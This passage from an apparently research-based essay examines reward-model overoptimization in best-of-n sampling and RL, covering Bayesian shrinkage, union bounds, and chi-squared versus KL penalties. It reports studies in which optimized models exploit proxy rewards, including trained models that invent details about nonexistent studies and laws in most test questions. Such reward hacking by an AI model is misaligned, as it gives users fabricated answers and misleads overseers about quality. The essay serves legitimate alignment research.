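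The evidence for a logarithm of some kind is strong, but the evidence for its square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. With noise-free labels, the square root fit better for the two larger proxies, by a small but statistically significant margin. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with reweighting by the exponential of the score, which imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The gold scores were not normally distributed for any of the four prompts they examined, so the fit does not seem to depend closely on normality.

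These fits describe the height of the peak, but a designer choosing n needs its location. In Gao's best-of-n formula, the height is α/2 times the location in d. If α did not change with the data, the KL divergence at the peak would also grow roughly with log M, but Gao and colleagues found that α does change. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The benefit may therefore come partly from the variety of prompts and not only from the number of comparisons. Their search also stopped at 8,192 drafts, so the results would not show any later peak.

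### Gold models are models too

A gold model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues report the answers that a small proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 drafts it selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 30,000 drafts it selected a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. A person would call the second answer worse, but it counts as an improvement in the data. They acknowledge that their experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want.

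Errors that the gold model and the proxy share are harder to detect. Gao's gold model and proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, while Aouad's gold model came from a different family than the proxies. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge from the same family as their proxies. It agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but nobody measured its agreement with people on the trained models' stories. In one setting, 94% of the outputs with the highest gold rating began with the same line. The gold judge also usually favoured writers trained by judges that gave immediate verdicts over writers trained by judges that reasoned first. Another judge chose the first group in only 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance.

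Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging two gold models from different families and checking them against outside judges, which agreed with the average on 85% to 87% of pairs. During reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the gold score levelled off and hardly fell, while 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score did not appear in the gold score. Yet models trained against one of the proxies invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. Ordinary prompts rarely ask about such things, so an average score over them barely reflects this failure.

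Fewer studies use human judges. One is *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a system for simulating human feedback. It reports that when crowdworkers supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, win rates rose and then fell for best-of-n and for two training methods. The fall disappeared when a single GPT-4 prompt replaced the crowdworkers in both roles. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, but its verdicts were much more consistent than theirs. The fall returned when the researchers simulated 13 different annotators and randomly flipped a quarter of the training labels. A very consistent judge can therefore make heavy search look safer than it would be with human labels, and Gao's noise-free labels may have had this effect.

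Problems with checkable answers don't need a gold model. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct draft and the highest-scoring incorrect one. As the number of drafts grows, the spread of the scores comes to matter more than their average. Suppose half of all drafts are correct and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct drafts, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones. With two drafts of each kind, the best correct one scores 1.56 on average and the best incorrect one 0.85. With 500 of each, the averages are 4.04 and 4.56, so the system usually returns a wrong answer.

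Yano and colleagues used several widely used reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. As n increased, accuracy kept rising, levelled off or fell, depending on the problems, the language model and the reward model. A limit on n that prevents a loss of accuracy for one combination of models and tasks could therefore reduce accuracy for another.

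## Would correct probabilistic reasoning need a margin that grows?

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, harder search could not lower the expected true value as long as the proxy score was a posterior mean. The main argument against growing margins generalises this result. If the designer has the right prior over true values and the right model of the errors, each option's posterior mean already accounts for selection, so the designer does not need to correct further for the number of options.

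Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian estimation as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay that quotes their paper at length, describes the steps as choosing a prior for the true values, modeling how the estimates scatter around them, combining the two with Bayes' rule, and ranking the options by posterior mean. An unbiased estimate is right on average for any given true value, but a system making a choice has only the estimates. It needs a number that is right on average given those estimates, which the posterior mean is by definition. Because the estimates also determine which option ranks first, learning that an option ranked first adds no information beyond them.

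The statistician A. P. Dawid argued in 1994 that Bayesian conclusions about a quantity are the same whether someone chose it in advance or because of the data. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated this by simulating pools of ten options, with a standard deviation of 1 in their true values and 2 in the errors of their scores. He took a random option from each of 500 pools and the highest-scoring option from each of another 500. The winners had higher scores, but in both cases the expected true value was about a fifth of the score. An option that scores 3 is therefore worth 0.6 on average, whether it is a random pick or the best of ten. Senn explains that someone who knows the prior has in effect already seen an unlimited number of options, so nine more rivals add no information about the winner.

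*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) applies the same reasoning to statistical tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps false alarms rare by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which amounts to a margin that grows with the search. Gelman and colleagues instead estimate all the effects in one model, which pulls each estimate toward the common average and pulls noisier estimates harder. In a study of coaching for a college admission test, one school had a raw gain of 28 points with a standard error of 15, and another had a gain of 18 points with a standard error of 10. The model reduced these gains to 11 and 10 points.

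They also simulated 1,000 such studies of eight schools, with small real differences between schools. Uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With the joint model, the figures were 5% and 89%. The model corrects very little when the real differences are large. For US states' average mathematics scores, it supported more confident claims than a standard correction for multiple tests. Gelman and colleagues accept that traditional corrections can make sense where many effects are exactly zero, as in genetics, and that their approach relies more on the model.

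A designer who knows how large the errors are can estimate the prior from the pool itself. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of coins. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine labels differ from the true count by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. The nine noisy labels have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce about 67, so the nine boxes must hold nearly equal numbers of coins. Shrinking the noisy labels toward their mean by 67/72 of the distance puts the box marked 60 at about 49 coins, just below the exact box. All nine actually held 45. This method is harder to apply to reward-model scores, because the designer can see their total spread but not how much of it is error.

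### The threshold for adopting a change

Hu and Tang's acceptance threshold follows from the same reasoning. With μ again the average true effect of a proposed change, and s² and e² the variances of the true effects and of the independent errors, a change with measured gain x has the posterior mean

μ + (x − μ) × s²/(s² + e²)

This is positive when x exceeds −μe²/s². The threshold does not depend on the number of candidates, because each candidate's posterior mean depends only on its own score. A larger pool makes it more likely that some candidate clears the threshold, but any candidate that does is worth adopting on average. If every change does exactly 1 point of harm, s is zero, so the threshold is infinite and the system never adopts anything.

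Shared error brings the number of candidates in. If the current version in Hu and Tang's loops was unlucky on the selection items, all the candidates look better than they are. Let c² be the variance of this shared error, d² the variance of each candidate's individual error, n the number of candidates and x̄ their average measured gain. The posterior mean becomes

μ + (x − x̄) × s²/(s² + d²) + (x̄ − μ) × s²/(s² + d² + nc²)

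The middle term compares a candidate with its rivals. The shared error cancels in that comparison, so the term doesn't depend on n. The last term depends on how much better the whole pool scored than expected. Four candidates might all be unusually good, but the average true effect of a large pool is almost certainly close to μ. Any excess in a large pool is therefore mostly shared error, and the formula discounts it more heavily as n grows.

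Suppose all three variances are 1, the average change does 1 point of harm, the pool's average measured gain is 1 and the winner's measured gain is 2.5. The winner's posterior mean is 0.08 with 4 candidates, so the system should adopt it, but −0.14 with 16, so the system should not. The measured gain the winner needs for adoption has risen from 2.33 to 2.78, though with this pool average it can never exceed 3. When a pool's average measured gain is lower than expected, adding candidates lowers the threshold instead. Averaged over pools, the threshold is the same for any number of candidates.

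Candidates can also share part of their true value. Senn considers drugs from a class of similar compounds, with true values of variance 1 around zero and errors of variance one half. Considered alone, a compound that measures 3 has a posterior mean of 2. Suppose the other compounds in its class measure 1 on average. If differences within classes account for only a fifth of the variance in true value, Senn's formula gives the top compound a posterior mean of 1.71 in a class of five and 1.58 in a class of 100. If they account for four fifths, the figures are 2.08 and 2.21, because an average of 1 is evidence that the class is good. The number of candidates matters here because their scores are evidence about the class, and having more of them can raise or lower the estimate.

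μ can also change over the rounds of a long search. On the TREC question-sorting task, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites in Hu and Tang's loops improved on the original one-sentence instruction, which suggests a threshold below zero. In later rounds, the average rewrite did 0.2 to 13.5 points of harm, depending on the setting. If true effects and errors had equal variance, the right threshold in each setting would equal that average harm. Hu and Tang therefore estimated separate priors for the first round and for later ones. A deeper search may thus need a higher threshold even when the number of candidates per round stays the same.

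### A guarantee for every option at once

The case for a growing margin starts from a stricter requirement. A designer may want a margin t such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no option in the pool is worth less than its score minus t. If the errors are normal with standard deviation e, the probability that a particular error exceeds t is at most exp(−t²/(2e²)). The probability that any of n errors exceeds t is at most n times that. Setting this limit equal to δ and solving for t gives

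t = e × √(2 log(n/δ))

At δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.45e for one option, 4.45e for a thousand and 5.80e for a million. This argument, called a union bound, needs no prior and holds however the errors are correlated. It is somewhat cautious, because margins of 1.64e, 3.88e and 5.32e would be enough if the errors were independent. Since the margin covers every option in the pool, it covers whichever one is picked, even if an opponent picks it.

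Bayesian reasoning can also give a lower bound on the winner's true value. With s = e = 1, an option's true value given its score has a standard deviation of 0.71, so with 95% probability it is no more than 1.16 below the posterior mean. That allowance is the same at every n. The total deduction from the winner's score still grows with n, because shrinkage removes half of the score and the winner's score rises with n.

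| Options (n) | Winner's average score | Deduction for the Bayesian floor | Deduction for the union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.16 | 2.45 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 3.46 | 4.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 4.60 | 5.80 |

For a typical winner, then, the two deductions increase by similar amounts. But for a given score, only the union bound's deduction depends on the size of the pool. An option that scores 4 has a Bayesian floor of 0.84 in a pool of any size, while its floor under the union bound falls from 1.55 when it is the only option to −1.80 when it is one of a million.

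The probabilities also mean different things. The Bayesian 95% is an average over the prior, and selection can make the intervals' accuracy uneven across true values. *Selective Inference*, a set of lecture notes by García Rasines, describes a simulation that kept only positive observations. The 90% intervals still contained the true value 90% of the time on average, but their accuracy varied far more from one true value to another than without selection. A designer who needs protection for each kind of option, not only on average, has a reason to prefer the union bound.

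Someone without a prior can also estimate the bias and subtract it. Iyengar and colleagues derive a criterion that does this for decisions fitted to data. It generalises the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a statistical model for each parameter it fits. On a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, the uncorrected estimate of the cost was too low and the estimate from five-fold cross-validation was too high, while the criterion came close enough to the true costs to identify the best setting. Such a correction depends on how freely the decision can adapt to noise in the data, and the number of options may be a poor measure of that.

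### Exact and noisy candidates in the same pool

An invented example shows how a growing coefficient and a fixed rule can both be correct. A pool contains n candidates with exact scores and n with noisy scores, whose errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. True values in both groups are standard normal. As before, m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. On average, the highest-scoring exact candidate has a score and a true value of m, while the highest-scoring noisy candidate has a score of √2 × m, or about 1.41m, but a true value of only about 0.71m.

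Suppose the system ranks candidates by a lower confidence bound, which subtracts λ from every noisy score and nothing from the exact ones. On average, the noisy group comes out ahead whenever 1.41m − λ exceeds m, so λ must be at least 0.41m to prevent this.

| Candidates per group (n) | Best exact score | Best noisy score | True value of that noisy candidate | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.73 |
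| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 2.01 |

With λ = 1, the exact group leads until there are about 80 candidates in each group. With 1,000 in each, the noisy group leads, and choosing its top candidate instead of the best exact one lowers the true value by almost a full point.

Shrinkage toward the prior mean leaves the exact scores unchanged and halves the noisy ones. The best noisy candidate then scores 0.71m on average, compared with m for the best exact one, so the exact group leads at every n without retuning the rule. A noisy candidate still wins in some pools, but only when it has the highest expected true value.

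The lower confidence bound needs retuning because it deducts the same amount from every noisy score, while shrinkage deducts more from higher ones. λ therefore has to rise as the search finds higher scores. A large fixed λ would also work for any practical search, since at λ = 3 the exact group would lead until each group had more than a trillion candidates. But in smaller searches it would penalize noisy candidates too heavily. A noisy candidate that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, yet with λ = 3 it would lose to an exact candidate worth 1.1.

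### A prior that is wrong in the tails

All of this assumes that the designer knows the distribution of true values, including its extremes, where a strong search finds the candidates it selects. García Rasines gives Tweedie's formula, which shows how strongly the deduction depends on those extremes. For normal errors with variance e², the posterior mean equals the score plus e² times the slope of the log density of the scores. Where higher scores quickly become rarer, the slope is steeply negative and the deduction is large.

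Consider two priors with the same mean and standard deviation, both equal to 1. One is normal. The other is exponential, so very good options are less rare. If e = 1, the two priors imply these expected true values:

| Score | Normal prior | Exponential prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 9.0 |

For scores between 0 and 3, the deductions under the two priors differ by less than a quarter of a point. At high scores, the deduction keeps growing under the normal prior but stays at 1 under the exponential prior. If true values are exponential, a score above 6 turns up about once in 245 options and a score above 10 about once in 13,000. A designer who checked a few dozen options could easily miss the difference, while a large search would reach scores where it matters. In this case the normal prior is too cautious. A normal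 model of the errors is not cautious enough when the errors are heavy-tailed.

In *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, Senn (2012) similarly complains that priors which seem to assume little are "infinitely informative about themselves", because they fix the whole distribution of true effects. Learning its shape from data might take hundreds or thousands of known effects. A deliberately vague prior does not solve the problem. With s = 10 and e = 1, a score of 4 shrinks only to 3.96. García Rasines points out that when there is selection, a vague prior makes the strong assumption that true values are probably too large for selection to matter much.

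### Failures outside the model

Suppose true values and errors are normal with standard deviations of 1, but one option in 10,000 triggers a fault in the scorer that adds 10 points. A pool of 1,000 options has about a 10% chance of containing a faulty option, which then nearly always wins. If the designer's model leaves out the fault, a score of 10 has a posterior mean of 5, although the faulty option's true value is about zero. The union bound also fails, since with e = 1 it deducts only 4.45 points at n = 1,000. Both methods use the same wrong error model, and the union bound's slow growth does not correct for it.

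Including the fault in the model greatly changes the estimate, even if the probability assigned to it is far too low. If the model assigns the fault a probability of one in a billion, a score of 10 is still about 72 times more likely to come from the fault than from an ordinary option, and the posterior mean drops to 0.07. Again, nothing needs to change with n. But the designer has to think of the fault, or something similar, beforehand.

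*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), an essay on AI alignment, argues that this difficulty is fundamental. Strong Bayesian guarantees usually require one of the hypotheses under consideration to be true, but the world is more complicated than any model a system can hold. A weighted average of several imperfect objectives is also imperfect. It may withstand more optimisation than the individual objectives, but according to the essay, there is no reason to expect it to withstand unlimited optimisation.

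Including the true objective among the hypotheses may not be enough. Suppose it has a weight of 0.3, and the other hypotheses, which together have a weight of 0.7, all favour a plan that gains 10 points by their standards but loses 20 by the true one. The plan's expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point, so a system that maximises expected gain carries it out. A reply to the essay objects that the true objective may penalise the loss of anything important much more steeply. If the loss were 30 points, the expected gain would be −2 and the system would reject the plan. The objection is sound, but it depends on the designer knowing in advance that such losses are steep.

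According to the essay, calibration is a better remedy than Bayesian updating for ordinary selection error. Estimates are calibrated if systematically raising or lowering all those at a given level would not improve them. Checking past scores against outcomes can establish calibration for scores that occur often, but not for extreme scores that have rarely or never occurred. *AISC team report*, a later study of the same question, holds that ideal beliefs would avoid the problem as far as the available knowledge allows. It adds that the prior is difficult to specify and the updating is computationally hard.

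### Errors that the search itself seeks out

Suppose the designer knows that the average error variance in the pool of exact and noisy candidates is 0.5, but not which candidates are noisy. Shrinking every score by a third is right for a randomly chosen candidate with typical uncertainty, but it preserves the order of the scores, so the highest-scoring noisy candidate keeps its lead over the highest-scoring exact one. That noisy candidate's shrunken score is too high by 0.42 points on average with 16 candidates per group, by 0.76 with 1,000 and by 1.15 with a million. Here the remaining correction does grow with the search, because the search finds the candidates for which the error model is most wrong.

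Repeated attempts to get a good score for the same option cause a related problem. García Rasines describes a distinction that the statistician Daniel Yekutieli drew in 2012. Suppose a university sees exam grades only for the students it admitted. It can use the ordinary posterior to estimate each admitted student's ability, but it has to correct for selection to estimate the average ability at the students' old school, because that average stayed fixed while the university saw only the higher grades.

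Scoring 16 different drafts once each resembles estimating each student's ability, whereas having a noisy judge score one draft 16 times and recording only the highest score resembles estimating the school's average. If the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, a draft worth 0 gets a top score of 1.77 on average. Halving that score, which is correct for a single reading when s = e = 1, would give an estimate of 0.88, and the excess would grow with every further reading. If all 16 scores were kept, they could be averaged, with no correction needed for the number of attempts. Dawid's argument therefore holds only if the posterior uses all the data from the search, including the discarded scores.

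## Can a fixed penalty on departing from the base policy make extra search harmless?

Bayesian correction needs a prior over true values and a good model of the errors. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume only that the reward model is accurate on average for the base policy's ordinary answers, and ask how well any selection method can then do. They prove that a fixed penalty of the right form can protect against an unlimited number of drafts. Its best size depends on the reward model and the prompt, but not on the number of drafts.

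### What a small average error allows

The reward error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between proxy score and true value over the base policy's answers to a prompt. Both run from 0 to 1 here. Regret is measured against a better policy, the comparator, such as one that gives only correct answers. The coverage coefficient, C, is the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparator to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the comparator's answers. If the base policy is right 5% of the time and the comparator gives only those right answers, in the same proportions, each is 20 times likelier under the comparator, so C is 20. A low C means that the base policy covers the good answers well.

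A small average error still leaves room for large errors on rare answers. With ε = 0.05, the scores of 1% of answers could all be off by 0.5. Alternatively, 0.25% of answers could be worthless but have perfect scores, an error of 1. Selection can make such answers common. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error among the selected answers is at most ε times the square root of their average density ratio.

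No method that uses only the drafts, their probabilities and their scores can avoid this problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove that for any such method, and any C of at least 16 that the base policy allows, there is a problem instance with coverage coefficient at most C on which the regret is at least ε√C/4. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, that is 0.125, however many drafts the method uses. The proof works because many different sets of true values fit the same scores, so whatever the method selects, the errors could lie exactly where its choices differ from the comparator's.

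### Why best-of-n has to compromise

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that once n is large enough, the regret is at most about

C × log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

leaving out constant factors and smaller terms. The falling term is the risk that the pool lacks answers as good as the comparator's. Someone who knew the comparator could imitate it by accepting some drafts and rejecting others, and the imitation would improve with more drafts. Best-of-n always picks a draft with at least as high a proxy score as the imitator's choice.

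The rising term is the harm from overoptimization. The density ratio under best-of-n can't exceed n, so the average error of the winners can't exceed ε√n. With ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.2 at n = 16 and 0.8 at n = 256. The table adds the falling term for C = 2, with all constants set to 1 for illustration.

| Drafts (n) | Falling term | Rising term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
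| 39 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

At the best n, the bound shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate therefore lowers the bound about 100-fold, while the limit that applies to every method falls 1,000-fold. A better proof alone couldn't remove this gap, because for every n there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-n has a regret of at least roughly ε^(2/3). Choosing n from the error and the coverage alone therefore can't remove it either.

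Best-of-n falls short because n sets the computation budget and is also the only limit on how far selection departs from the base policy. The hard problems in the proof show how these two roles conflict. In them, the base policy gives answer i with probability 3/4ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The comparator gives answer i with probability 1/2ⁱ for the first ten answers and keeps a constant density ratio of 1,024 after that. Its average density ratio is only 4.3, but its probability is spread over ever rarer answers. Best-of-n needs a large n to find them, but each increase in n also allows rarer errors to determine which answer is selected.

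When the comparator's largest density ratio is small too, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. This condition often holds for problems with right and wrong answers. In the example with 5% right answers, every density ratio is 20, so the largest equals the average.

### A penalty that outgrows the error

Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims at a target policy that maximises

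expected proxy score − (β/2) × chi-squared divergence from the base policy

where the chi-squared divergence is again the average density ratio minus one. Raising an answer's density ratio brings in more of its score, but the cost of each further increase grows in proportion to the ratio already reached. The best balance makes the density ratio a straight-line function of the score, clipped at zero:

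density ratio = max(0, (score − h)/β)

The cutoff h is a normalising constant, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Answers that score below h are never selected.

Suppose the base policy has five equally likely answers, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The five density ratios must average 1, so the amounts by which scores exceed h must add up to 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This puts h at 0.55. The top two answers exceed it by 0.35 and 0.15, so their density ratios are 3.5 and 1.5, and the target policy gives them 70% and 30% of the time. Other values of β give these probabilities:

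| Proxy score | β = 0.04 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 70% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody can list all the answers a language model might give, so the algorithm estimates h from n drafts. It sorts their scores and drops the lowest ones until the remaining scores imply a cutoff just below them. To sample from the target policy, it then uses rejection sampling on a new batch of n drafts, accepting each with a probability proportional to its density ratio and returning the first one it accepts. The largest possible ratio in the example is (1 − 0.55)/0.1 = 4.5, so the algorithm accepts a draft that scores 0.9 with probability 3.5/4.5, or 78%, and one that scores 0.7 with probability 33%. If it rejects all n drafts, it returns one more from the base policy, but with n = 20 the chance of this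 is below 1%.

The target policy does not depend on n. More drafts make the estimate of h more precise and a failure to accept less likely, but once there are enough drafts for both, adding more changes almost nothing. In the example, best-of-n would return the top-scoring answer 67% of the time with 5 drafts and 99% of the time with 20, while the target policy returns it 70% of the time regardless of n. In general, the density ratio under the target policy can't exceed 1 + 1/β, which is 11 for β = 0.1. The penalty makes extra drafts harmless by stopping them from strengthening the selection. If search strength means divergence from the base policy, a fixed β limits the search itself.

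The guarantee follows from a short argument about the target policy. Let C′ be the average density ratio of its answers. Because the target policy maximises the penalised score, the comparator's proxy score can exceed the target's by at most (β/2)(C − C′). Moving from proxy scores to true values adds at most ε√C for the comparator's errors and ε√C′ for the target's. Together,

regret ≤ ε√C + βC/2 + (ε√C′ − βC′/2)

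The part in brackets is what selection could cost through errors, minus what the penalty charges for it. As selection moves away from the base policy, the possible error grows with the square root of C′, but the penalty grows in proportion to C′ and eventually overtakes it. The bracket is never larger than ε²/(2β), so

regret ≤ ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

The right-hand side is smallest at β = ε/√C, where it equals 2ε√C. This is eight times the limit that applies to every method. Huang and colleagues prove that the actual algorithm, with its estimated cutoff, satisfies the same bound up to constant factors for every sufficiently large n. The algorithm needs about √C/ε drafts, times a logarithmic factor, while any method that matches the general limit needs at least about 1/ε drafts.

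With ε = 0.05 and C = 4, the best β is 0.025, whether the system draws 1,000 drafts or a million. The best penalty is weaker when the reward model is more accurate. It is also weaker when the comparator's good answers are rarer under the base policy, because a strong penalty would keep the system from reaching them. Choosing such a comparator means accepting a larger possible loss, since the bound grows with √C.

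### Why a KL penalty protects less

A fixed KL penalty also defines a target policy that does not depend on n, so extra drafts eventually stop mattering. The two target policies differ, however. KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the density ratio, while the possible error grows with the square root of that ratio, so the error can outgrow the penalty.

Suppose 99.75% of answers score 0.5 and are worth 0.5, while the other 0.25% score 1 because of a fault and are worth 0. The reward error is then 0.05. A comparator that gives only ordinary answers has a C of about 1, so the best β is about 0.05. With the chi-squared penalty, the target policy gives a faulty answer 2.7% of the time. A KL penalty with the same coefficient multiplies the odds of a faulty answer by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000, so its target policy gives a faulty answer 98% of the time. Best-of-n returns a faulty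 answer 4% of the time with 16 drafts, 47% with 256 and 92% with 1,000.

A KL coefficient of 0.2 would reduce the share of faulty answers to 3% in this example. But Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that on some problems no KL coefficient achieves the guarantee of the chi-squared penalty. Rejection sampling also takes much more computation with exponential weights, because the density ratio can be as large as exp(1/β). For β = 0.05, the ratio can reach about 485 million, compared with at most 21 for the chi-squared penalty.

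### Tests on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems from GSM8K, harder competition problems from MATH, and college-level mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used five small language models and four reward models, drew about 20,000 answers per question, and repeatedly sampled pools from those answers. As n grew, accuracy often rose and then fell under best-of-n, but rose almost steadily under the penalised method.

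For four of the language models, they also compared best-of-n at n = 8,192 with the penalised method at its best β. The results for Mistral-7B, as a percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draft, were:

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, penalised | GSM8K, best-of-n | MATH, penalised | MATH, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
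| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

The benefit was clearest with OASST, the weakest reward model, where the penalised method's average was never below that of best-of-n. With ArmoRM, it was below in 7 of 11 cases. Over all 44 combinations of task, language model and reward model, the penalised method had the higher average in 28 and best-of-n in 15, with one tie, though many differences were within the margin of error.

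This comparison favours the penalised method, because β was set to its best value each time while n was fixed at 8,192. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well. They attribute this to their choice of tasks, since theory predicts little difference where answers are either right or wrong. They expect the penalised method to have a larger advantage on tasks such as judging whole proofs, but have not tested this. Their one open-ended test used only 128 questions and was too noisy to show which method was better.

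The experiments also departed from the algorithm in the proof by falling back on best-of-n when rejection sampling accepted nothing. This fallback caused a small dip in accuracy when β was low. Overoptimization was milder than under best-of-n across a range of β values, but avoiding it entirely usually required tuning.

### Choosing the penalty without knowing the error

The best β depends on ε and C, and a designer rarely knows either, especially for individual prompts. Moderate errors in β are tolerable. Setting β four times too high or too low raises the bound for the target policy from 2ε√C to about 3.1ε√C, and an error of a factor of ten raises it to about 6.1ε√C.

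Larger mistakes are possible because ε is an average over typical answers. In the example with 0.25% faulty answers, a designer who checks 200 random answers has a 61% chance of seeing no faults. The measured error would then be zero, and the formula would set the penalty to zero. The guarantee holds for the true ε, but most of that can come from rare errors that a validation set of ordinary size may not contain.

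Even with the right β, the method guarantees only a minimum level of performance. With ε = 0.05 and C = 16, the regret can be as high as 0.4. If the comparator's answers are worth 0.9 on average, the method is guaranteed only 0.5, which could be worse than returning a single draft. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that performance may start above the minimum and decline towards it as n grows. A penalty can also be unnecessary. On one GSM8K problem they examined closely, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so best-of-n with enough drafts would have been right every time.

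### Is the penalty too cautious?

Yu and colleagues call the method overly conservative in practice and say it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Best-of-Tails*, using up to 1,024 drafts. Best-of-n and exponential weights eventually lost accuracy, while the chi-squared method stopped improving early. According to their analysis, linear weights are safer when many drafts score close to the maximum, while exponential weights are better at picking out the best drafts when high scores are rare. Their method uses the top scores for each prompt to estimate which case applies, and adjusts the form of the penalty between the two. It reached higher peak accuracy than the chi-squared method and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n and exponential weights, but they warn that the estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 drafts.

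Hsu and colleagues' evidence against the chi-squared method may be weaker than it looks. They write the method without a cutoff, weighting each draft in proportion to its score. In the example with five answers, this would give the top one a probability of 33% at any β, compared with 70% under the original formula at β = 0.1. If their experiments used this version, it would explain part of the early levelling-off.

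Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate and judge the reward model by how often it misranks a pair of ordinary answers. By these standards, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It can do badly on expected value when rare answers have very high true values, but such answers hardly affect a win rate. By the same standards, the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than the best alternative, even with its best β. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that the method usually does badly, but it means the method's optimality depends on true value having a meaningful numerical scale. Adam Block co-wrote the original paper, this critique and the one by Yu and colleagues.

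*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) also doesn't rely on a single score for each answer. It extends the analysis of coverage and error to models that only predict which of two answers people prefer, and whose predictions may form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). One of its algorithms repeatedly adjusts a policy by playing it against itself, with a KL penalty on each step. The algorithm's win rates varied little with the strength of that penalty, which suggests that choosing the coefficient may be less of a problem in some settings than the theory implies.

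More drafts also hurt best-of-n under win rate once n is too large. Sriraman and Block prove that a quantilizer drawing from the top 1/M of the pool avoids this. M caps the density ratio no matter how many drafts the system generates, but the designer has to tune M, just like β.

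## Do penalties on uncertain answers hold up as the search grows?

A chi-squared penalty treats two answers with the same score alike, even if one of the scores is much less reliable. A lower confidence bound deducts more from the less certain score. Whether it still works with thousands of drafts depends on how well the system can estimate the uncertainty of each answer's score, including those of the extreme answers that only a large search finds.

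### Three ways to estimate uncertainty

The most common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Their scores tend to be close on answers like those in the training data and further apart on others, so developers use the spread as the estimate.

Bayesian approximations can estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Training finds one setting of the model's weights, but slightly different weights might fit the comparisons almost as well. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) places a normal distribution around the trained weights, wide in the directions where a change barely affects the fit. An answer's score is uncertain if it varies a lot across that distribution. To keep the calculation manageable, the paper does this only for a small set of weights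 added during fine-tuning.

The third estimate is the one that Yu and colleagues use, the prediction error of a network trained on typical answers.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ensemble and Bayesian methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Most earlier studies had adopted one method without a thorough comparison. A method does well if its confidence intervals for two answers are separate when the reward model ranks them correctly and overlap when it ranks them wrongly. Performance depended most on the reward model's size and the model it was trained from. These tests used fixed sets of comparisons, so they don't show how the estimates behave on answers that a search has selected.

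### Ensembles of reward models

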